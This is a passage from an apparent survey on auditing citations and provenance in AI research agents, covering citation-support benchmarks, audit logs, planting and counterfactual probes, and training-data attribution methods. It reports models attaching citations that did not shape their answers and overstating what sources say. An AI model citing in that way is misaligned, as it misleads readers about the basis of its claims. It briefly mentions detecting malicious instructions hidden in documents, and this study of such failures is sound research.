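| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

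The GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search, while the other three are dedicated research agents. Gemini had the highest mean score on all four sets.

The judgement is partly subjective. Two people scored the same 73 claims, and their scores matched on 58% of them and were within one point on 96%. One of these annotators agreed with only 62% of the judge model's "materially smoothed" labels. The large gap between Gemini and the GPT models is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

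Some smoothing probably happens because agents rarely open the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and otherwise relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full cited documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

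### What the published citation scores measure

Benchmarks for research agents use similar names for very different measurements. The rates of invented links that Rao and colleagues reported, for instance, concern only whether a page exists. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, score three things separately: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. They tested 14 models, including these five:

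| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

"Fact check" here measures whether cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true. It judges each citation separately, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it can fail on both. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not it was meant to cover them. These scores are therefore not comparable with the 89% support that Xu and colleagues measured for Google's AI Overviews.

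More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, but longer research may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

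Even two measures of support can give opposite impressions of one product. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited research products as they stood in August 2025. For YouChat's research mode, 72.3% of citations led to a source that supported the statement, but 74.6% of the statements relevant to the question had no support in any listed source. This can happen if the accurate citations cluster on a few statements or on ones that don't answer the question. GPT-5's research mode did well on both measures, with 79.1% of citations accurate and 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported.

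The most recent of these benchmarks, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), assesses a report's evidence more broadly. It gave ChatGPT Deep Research, running GPT-6, an "Evidence" score of 86.1 out of 100, Claude Research 69.6 and Gemini Deep Research 46.1. A judge model produced these scores by rating each report's sources and support and by comparing pairs of reports. It looked up only selected claims, so the scores are not percentages of citations that support their claims. The judge agreed with people about which of two reports had better evidence, or whether they tied, in only 58.75% of 80 comparisons, its lowest agreement on any of the five qualities.

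### What to keep from each step

To locate an error, an auditor needs a longer answer record that covers every step:

| Step | What to keep | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Queries, results and snippets | Whether the agent found a better source and ignored it |
| Reading | The full text of each page as fetched, and any failed attempts | Whether a summary misstates the page |
| Notes | Each version, its author, its inputs and its citations | Which agent introduced the claim |
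| Merging | The notes the orchestrator read, plus its drafts and edits | Whether it changed the claim or dropped a citation |
| Final report | The page and passage behind each citation number | Whether the citation supports the sentence |

The full text of each page is especially important. Hirsch and colleagues could not test TrajectoryKit's search snippets because they had no access to the original pages. Failed attempts are also important, because an auditor who sees only that a page is missing can't tell whether the tool or the agent's reasoning failed. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates tool failures, such as a site blocking the agent, from reasoning failures, such as relying on a snippet without opening the page.

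*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that an ordinary activity log is not enough because it records queries, papers and code but not which evidence supports which claim. *LEDGER* (2026) proposes arranging the records around claims so that a reviewer can trace a result back to its evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also tracking contradictions and omitted evidence. That would help with smoothing, since SmoothScore searches only the cited documents and would miss a contradictory page that the agent read but never cited.

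The decisive mistake in a log is hard to find without links between claims and evidence. *FALAT* (2026), a method for general agent tasks, correctly identified the step where it occurred in 46.0% of runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of runs from hand-built ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that identifying the agent responsible is easier than identifying the step, because one agent may act many times in a run.

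Outsiders often have no log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research, mostly in computing. Code was public for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

An auditor who has only the final report can still open the links, compare each sentence with its cited pages and look for smoothing. Dead links also give a hint about how the system found its sources. Rao and colleagues found archived copies for 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent, which suggests that it had retrieved real pages from an outdated index. They found none for the dead links from four simpler OpenAI search models, which had probably invented the addresses.

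An auditor usually can't tell from the final report which agent made a mistake. One AI-Q report stated, without a citation, that the investment company Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price. The researcher's note had cited Berkshire's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator dropped the citation. Without the note, an auditor might find the letter independently but could not tell whether the system had used it.

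Rewriting can also remove the details needed to check a claim. In another AI-Q run, a researcher invented commands for scheduling changes to the size of a Google Cloud server cluster. The orchestrator replaced these commands, which a reader could have tried and seen fail, with a vague recommendation to use "managed capabilities". In the financial-analysis system in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), 60.7% of errors survived without any checking, and 58.4% survived with a check at the end.

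## Whether the cited source shaped the answer

The 2026 article supports the length given for the Tarn Hollow Bridge, but the model may have cited it only because it matched a figure from parametric memory. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation). They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

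1. The document was among those the model received as context.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, while document 2 only praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]". If it took the answer from document 1, the citation is faithful. If it already had the answer in memory and cited document 1 because it matched, the citation is post-rationalized. The answer reads the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened by comparing it with document 1. A citation of document 2 would be easier to catch, because that document contains the word "Berlin" but not the fact that Berlin is the capital.

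### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization with a planting probe:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers the same question again, using the altered passages.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

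They ran the probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The copied phrases were short, such as "Emperor penguin". When the researchers added them to an unrelated document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% for documents it had already cited for something else, and 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited. The last figure, which is the source of the widely quoted "up to 57%", counts only reruns in which the original statement reappeared, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. If none of the other reruns cited the altered document for the statement, the rate over all reruns would be about 36% to 40%.

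Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When they reran the question, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

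### What happens when nothing is planted

Some citations of an altered passage might have occurred without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control with the same passages but no planted words, and subtracted its rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate must be zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model, which always picks the top-scoring token, repeats its original answer. For passages swapped in from unrelated questions, the researchers had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2%.

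The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The control rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. After planting, the new answer cited the altered passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. Without the control, those rates would have suggested widespread post-rationalization, but planting had lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, the control rate was almost zero and the attributable rates were 11% to 20%, although three of the four samples were small.

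Wallat and colleagues ran no control, which makes their 55% hard to interpret. Their 57% does not have this problem, because it concerns passages the model had not cited. Khan and Bhuyan's lower rates for such passages may reflect the different model, the longer planted phrases or the decision to count every rerun:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
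| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The last three columns show search agents that other teams built from the same Qwen model by rewarding it for correct answers. This training left the rates about the same. Only one of the 12 differences from the original model was statistically significant, and in that case the agent (R-Search on RAGTruth) did worse. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The result makes sense because the rewards did not depend on the citations, so an agent that gave the right answer with the wrong marker lost no reward.

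All four models have 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages, although the agents normally run their own searches and might cite more faithfully when they choose what to read.

A switched citation is also hard to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan told the models to use only the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words. They acknowledge that citing it could therefore count as following instructions, and they did not check the cases by hand. That explanation is weak for the cartoon, where the planted words end before naming a role. But even there, the model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then attached the wrong marker. The probe shows that a marker can follow matching words, but it doesn't measure how many answers come from memory.

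van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found something similar inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that the model can generate a citation by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

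### Changing a fact in the source

A developer can test whether the cited source shaped the answer by changing the fact in the source. In the bridge example, they could replace 412 with 431 throughout the article and ask again. If the model answers 431, it relied on the article. If it still answers 412, it relied on parametric memory.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave passages with altered facts to six open-weight models of up to about 15 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from the model's memory rather than the passages. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims from memory. In one case, the altered passages dated the beginning of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two of those passages as the source.

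The results depend heavily on how the researchers edit the text. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original value in the title. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the change also mattered, as the same model's rate was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. It is sensible for a model to reject an absurd value, so for the bridge, 431 is a better test value than 4,120. A model that does not repeat the false figure may still have relied on the unedited article, which agreed with its memory.

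Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automatic support checks could identify the claims that came from memory. The checks did no better than chance. They attribute this to the model picking a source that agrees with its answer from memory, so the citation passes. This explains the result well for ordinary documents but not for the edited ones. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 claims from memory, and none of the cited passages contained the value in the claim. The small models that did the checking missed a mismatch that a careful human reader would have noticed.

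### Measuring influence by removal

Another way to test a passage's influence is to delete it and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. Suppose the model gives "412" a probability of 0.98 with the article and 0.40 without it. The drop in log-probability is ln 0.98 − ln 0.40, or about 0.90.

Deleting sentences one at a time takes a separate run for each. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many at once:

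1. Split the documents into sentences and randomly keep or delete each one.
2. Run the model on what remains and compute the probability *p* of the original statement.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if not, and the weight *wᵢ* is that sentence's influence score. The left side is the log odds of the statement, which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

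ContextCite can identify sources that influenced an answer without supporting it, which a support check would miss. For example, a sentence the model misread still gets a high score even though it supports nothing in the answer. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the documents, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The method needs the probability of a given text, which providers of closed models generally don't reveal. Developers who supply their own passages to a closed model can still delete one and see whether the answer or its citations change. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures influence this way. With sampling on, one changed answer may be due to chance, so developers should run the model several times both with and without the passage.

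### Two passages that each suffice

Suppose the search had returned a second article that also gives 412 metres, and that either article is enough for the model to write the figure. These are invented probabilities for the four possible combinations:

| Articles present | Probability of "412" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Only the first | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Only the second | 0.98 | 3.89 |
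| Neither | 0.40 | −0.41 |

Deleting either article alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time deletion gives both a score of zero, but deleting both cuts the probability to 0.40. An ordinary linear fit to the four rows gives each article a weight of 2.15, half of the 4.30 that one article would get if the other did not exist. These weights are more informative than two zeros, but they don't show which article the model used, because the table would look the same whether it had used the first, the second or both.

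Real documents often state a fact more than once, for example in a chart and again in the text. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four models sets of six pages in which the fact needed for the answer appeared more than once. They covered either the location that a benchmark listed as the source or every copy they had found. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed source was covered but not when every copy was. Covering only the listed source would have missed that these answers depended on the document. The attribution method ContextCite scored listed sources with copies elsewhere about a third as high as those without copies. Removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

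A model's memory of a fact from training works like another copy of that fact, except that an auditor can't delete it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on a set of documents and compared the influence scores of the same passages before and after. They tested four methods, including ContextCite and *AttriBoT* (2024), which approximates one-at-a-time deletion with less computation. The rankings changed considerably, with an agreement of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. For three of the methods, the scores tended to fall once the model had learned the material. The researchers also used the scores to guess whether a passage came from the training documents, but were right only about half the time, as chance would predict.

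Whether these low scores are a failure, as Trinh and colleagues treat them, depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the model can state the fact without the passage, a low score correctly predicts that deleting the passage will change little, but it doesn't mean the model ignored the passage.

### Newer ways to score influence

Several newer methods reduce the computation that removal tests need or use the tests differently. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which uses the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the model draws on each earlier token. AT2 learns from training examples which attention weights best predict the effect of deletions. It can then score a new answer without deleting anything, about as accurately as methods that do. But because it predicts the effects of deletions,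 AT2, like removal tests, can't show which of two articles the model used when either would have been enough.

*SelfCite* (2025) trains models to cite better by rewarding citations that are both necessary and sufficient:

reward = ln *P*(statement | only the cited sentences) − ln *P*(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

With the probabilities in the table, citing one of the two articles gives a reward of ln 0.98 − ln 0.98 = 0, while citing both gives ln 0.98 − ln 0.40 ≈ 0.90. The reward therefore encourages a model to cite every copy of a fact, even if it used only one.

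*MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among sources with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds to every possible group of the others. Two equally good articles would each get half the credit. However, it bases credit on scores for how well each source supports each point in the answer, so it doesn't test what caused the model to write the answer.

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on their own task of identifying claims that came from memory. One of the best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without the documents. On Qwen2.5-7B, it achieved an AUROC of 0.78, while ContextCite scored 0.51, which is about chance. But on every model tested, at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The signal mainly detects whether a model can produce a value without the documents, and models often use the document's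 value even when they can. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without documents for 220 of the claims, but it gave the false value from the edited passage in 191 of them.

### Whether influence matters if the source supports the claim

A sceptic could argue that readers don't need any of these tests:

1. A reader follows a citation to find out whether the claim is true.
2. A reliable source that supports the claim is equally good evidence whatever led the model to write it.
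3. The reader can tell whether the source supports the claim.
4. Therefore, it doesn't matter to the reader whether the source influenced the model.

For a simple fact like the length of a bridge, this is mostly right. If the citation leads to an engineer's survey that gives 412 metres, the reader has a good reason to believe the figure, even if the model never used the survey. Human authors also look up references for things they already know. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they describe a passage that agrees with a claim as "lacking confirmatory power" because the model did not use it to produce the claim.

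A model may cite a source because it agrees with the answer the model would have given without the search. If a search returns one page that says 412 metres and another that says 398, the model can cite a supporting page for either figure. The claim looks well supported in both cases, and the reader would have to check the page the model didn't cite to find the disagreement.

The third premise is often false in law and medicine, where judging support may take expert knowledge. Van Dort and Heuss describe a medical system that recalls an answer about drug interactions from its training and cites a document that happens to agree. A patient who can't interpret the document may take the citation as a sign that the answer came from it. That would be false even if the answer were right, and the patient could not tell if the system's next answer were wrong. Evidence that the document shaped the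 answer would not be enough to protect the patient, because a model can misread a document it uses. Someone qualified would still have to check whether the document supports the answer.

The first premise leaves out people who want to know what the model would have answered without the source, or with a different version of it. Suppose a hospital plans to revise its dosage guideline. A model that has memorized the old dose may keep giving it while citing the new guideline, much as the model in the Seljuk example cited passages that gave another year. Support checks before the revision would not reveal the problem, because the guideline still gives the dose the model memorized. Changing the dose in a test copy of the guideline could reveal it.

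An auditor who finds an error in the 2026 article about the bridge can likewise delete the article from the saved passages and rerun the question several times. If the model still usually answers 412 metres, withdrawing the article will not be enough to correct the answer.

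## Tracing an answer to training data

Suppose a developer turns search off and asks for the length of the Tarn Hollow Bridge again. The model answers "412 metres" from parametric memory, so there is no citation to open and no passage to delete. Anything the model learned about the bridge came from its training data. A training document can contain the same words as the answer, state the same fact, or have made the answer more likely. These invented documents show that one relation does not guarantee the others:

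| Training document | Same words | Same fact | Made "412" more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brochure about a pier: "It is 412 metres long" | Yes | No | Perhaps slightly |
| An engineer's table: "Tarn Hollow Br., 412 m" | No | Yes | Probably |
| A list of other bridges in the county, most of them about 410 metres long | No | No | Possibly |

Worledge and colleagues define a separate test for each relation. They suggest that a model has memorized a text if a training document both matches the output exactly and strongly influenced it. Training-data attribution estimates which training documents made a given output more likely. It concerns only the last column, which is also the hardest to fill in.

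### Finding the same words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this while the user waits:

1. From each word of the answer, find the longest run of tokens that appears verbatim in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence, and the tool drops runs that lie inside longer ones.
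2. Keep the runs that are longest and contain the rarest tokens, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. The 40-token bridge answer would keep two.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight.

The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there, like a dictionary. For each starting point in the answer, it looks up where the text from that point on would fall in the index. Even if the full text isn't in the training data, one of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it, so one lookup is enough. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Tracing an answer took 4.46 seconds on average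 on a server without GPUs.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer or as a citation for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, in which one matching run is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The run names neither the singer nor the contest, so it could appear on a page about somebody else. Even a page that contains a whole sentence from the answer may have had little effect on the answer if the same fact appeared in thousands of other training documents.

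A search for exact matches can also miss the real source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and then tried to trace the snippets with OLMoTrace. The new names broke long matches into short runs that many files shared, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. Rewording a sentence of ordinary prose would have much the same effect.

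### Estimating influence

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if the developer removed one document from the training data and trained the model again. Testing every document this way would take one training run each, so the method works from the finished model instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for the influence of a document *z* on an answer *q*:

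influence = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(*z*) is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how fast the loss on the document changes as that weight changes. ∇L(*q*) is the corresponding list for the answer. If we leave out H⁻¹ for now, the formula multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The total is high if changing the weights to make the document more probable also makes the answer more probable.

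H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, removing one document barely changes the weights, because larger changes would raise the loss on the other documents. The inverse, H⁻¹, therefore shrinks the contribution of those weights and enlarges the contribution of weights that can change with little effect on the loss.

Take an invented model with two weights that don't interact, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5. The answer's gradient is (2, 1).

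| Document | Gradient | Score without H⁻¹ | Score with H⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2/4 + 3/0.5 = 6.5 |
| B | (3, 0) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6/4 + 0 = 1.5 |

Without the Hessian, document B looks slightly more influential. With it, document A is far ahead.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC does this layer by layer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which approximates the Hessian and also uses random projection to compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Even compressed, the gradients for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

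The formula has another weakness, which more computing power would not fix. It assumes that training stopped at a point where no small change to the weights could lower the loss, and developers rarely train language models that far. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual workarounds change what the score measures, so it may no longer estimate the effect of removing a document.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

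*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Its results therefore concern how the model became able to produce a response, and they don't explain why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

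In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining data by influence for one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. The sample may have missed documents that were more influential.

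For arithmetic and algebra problems, the answer almost never appeared in the training documents that influenced the model's answers. Many of these documents showed how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or code for the slope of a line, and the same documents tended to influence answers to many problems of one type. If a model calculates the age of a bridge from its opening date, the result may not appear in any training document.

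Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts to search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. For each fact, they measured whether the top ten passages included one that stated it, and how much the answer's probability rose after one more training step on a retrieved passage.

| Method | Found a passage stating the fact | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
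| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model's predictions. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa." TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. Other results look like noise, such as a podcast about comics that TrackStar returned for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

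The measure of influence may exaggerate the gap, because it uses an extra step at the end of training and so measures what a passage can still add. If the model learned the fact from a passage early on, that passage may have little left to add. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, though the gap did not close.

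Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the sentences that mention it. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then removed the sentences that named both parts of a fact it had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that name was very common, and trained a second model on the rest. The first model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts they considered, and the second still answered about 400 of those 660 correctly. Their filter may have missed some sentences, and because the test was multiple choice, some correct answers may have been guesses.

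For the 261 facts that the second model lost, the researchers checked which sentences an influence function ranked highest. Only 19% of the top ten named both parts of the fact, while 66% named just one. An auditor tracing "412 metres" will therefore often find that the top result is not a page about the bridge's length.

The search for the origin of an error can also fail. Chang and colleagues looked at 1,592 questions that their model got wrong and found passages stating the model's answer for only 28.5% of them. Many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. The model seems to have produced many of its real errors by combining partial associations.

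### Checking the estimates by retraining

The standard test of an attribution method removes random parts of the training data, retrains the model each time, and compares the real changes in loss with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 means that the method put the changes in exactly the right order, and 0 is chance. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, tested four methods with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019:

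| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

The best-performing method comes from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and works out how slightly lowering each document's weight would change the loss on an answer. On Gemma-2B, a Google model, the method's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the real results. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the method takes about as much computation as the training run.

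Two training runs on the same data normally produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random. Older methods can at best predict the average result over many such runs. MAGIC fixes the starting weights and the order, so it estimates how a document affected the specific model that produced the answer.

Both of these tests used fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on small models trained from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the computed numbers grew until 44.7% of the scores overflowed. After the researchers limited the growth, the correlation was still only 0.17 to 0.22. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 over 100-step windows on a larger model. A provider could therefore get reliable scores for a short stretch of training, but the documents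 that taught the model about the bridge might be anywhere in the run.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts that appeared only in their own documents, so they knew the source of each fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of those documents, and EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because each invented fact had distinctive words.

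They traced much of the problem to the loss. The standard gradient for a token contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Once the model has learned to predict a document's "412" with 99% confidence, that token therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even though it states the fact. Removing the factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the average recovery rate by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate set of real facts, removing the documents that the improved EK-FAC ranked highest cut the retrained model's accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% for the standard version.

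These corrections are promising, but Yu and colleagues still advise caution in disputes over copyright or credit. Different methods can also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports their claim. Retraining would reveal a bad choice, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking the attributions this way took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

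### When the training data are secret

Most users cannot use any of these methods. OLMoTrace requires the full training data, and influence functions require both the data and the weights. MAGIC and SOURCE also require model states saved during training. Quirke and colleagues point out that the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final weights, so outsiders can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

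An outsider can search the web for "412 metres" and the name of the bridge, but finding a page doesn't show that the developer trained on it. A membership inference test can sometimes show whether a model trained on a given text, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. According to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), such tests can detect model-written training data only if the tester has the exact text and open access to the model. Even a positive result would not show that the answer came from that text.

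The user could also ask the model where it learned the length. The model might name the county archive, but its answer would be weak evidence of the source. Training adjusts the weights without storing a record of which document caused which change, so the model can't look up the source. It generates "the county archive" token by token, as it would any other plausible text. Liu and colleagues mention research on models that can cite their pretraining documents, but those models needed special training.

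Models' descriptions of themselves also vary with how the user frames the question, as Šekrst (2026) found in *Who Put the I in AI?* after following two families of open models through training. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) takes a more favourable view of self-reports, citing experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour better than chance or accurately described habits they had learned. However, describing a learned habit is different from identifying the page a fact was learned from.

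### The model's own text as training data

The training data may include text that the model or an earlier version of it wrote. A web crawl could collect the 2026 article about the bridge, and the next version of the model could then give 412 metres from memory. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) warned that developers would have to find and exclude such text. Providers that train on users' conversations also train on the model's replies unless they filter them out.

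Developers often add model-written text to training data on purpose because it is cheaper than paying people to write examples. Sander and colleagues note that it can also get in by accident, when the people paid to write examples use a chatbot.

If the earlier model watermarked its text, the later model may pick up a trace of the watermark, an effect Sander's team calls radioactivity. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark used the previous two tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary and made the tokens in that quarter more likely. They then fine-tuned a different model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the pairs had the watermark.

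To test a model with open weights, they ran watermarked text through it and recorded the token it ranked first at each position, scoring 225,000 tokens in all. If the model had never trained on watermarked text, about 25% of these tokens should fall in the selected quarters. To test a model available only through a programming interface, they had it answer roughly 10,000 prompts and scored 600,000 tokens.

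The table shows the shares of watermarked training text that could be detected. The *p*-value is the chance that a model never trained on such text would produce a result at least as strong.

| What the tester has | Open weights | Programming interface only |
|---|---|---|
| The watermarked text used in training | 1% (*p* < 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (*p* < 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Only other text with the same watermark | 5% (*p* < 10⁻⁵) | 10% (*p* < 10⁻⁵) |

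These *p*-values depend on careful counting, because a model can copy the watermark from its prompt and common phrases can be counted many times. Sander and colleagues therefore skipped patterns that the model had just read and counted each remaining one only once. Without these precautions, the test through the programming interface gave clean models an average *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have falsely indicated that they had been trained on watermarked text.

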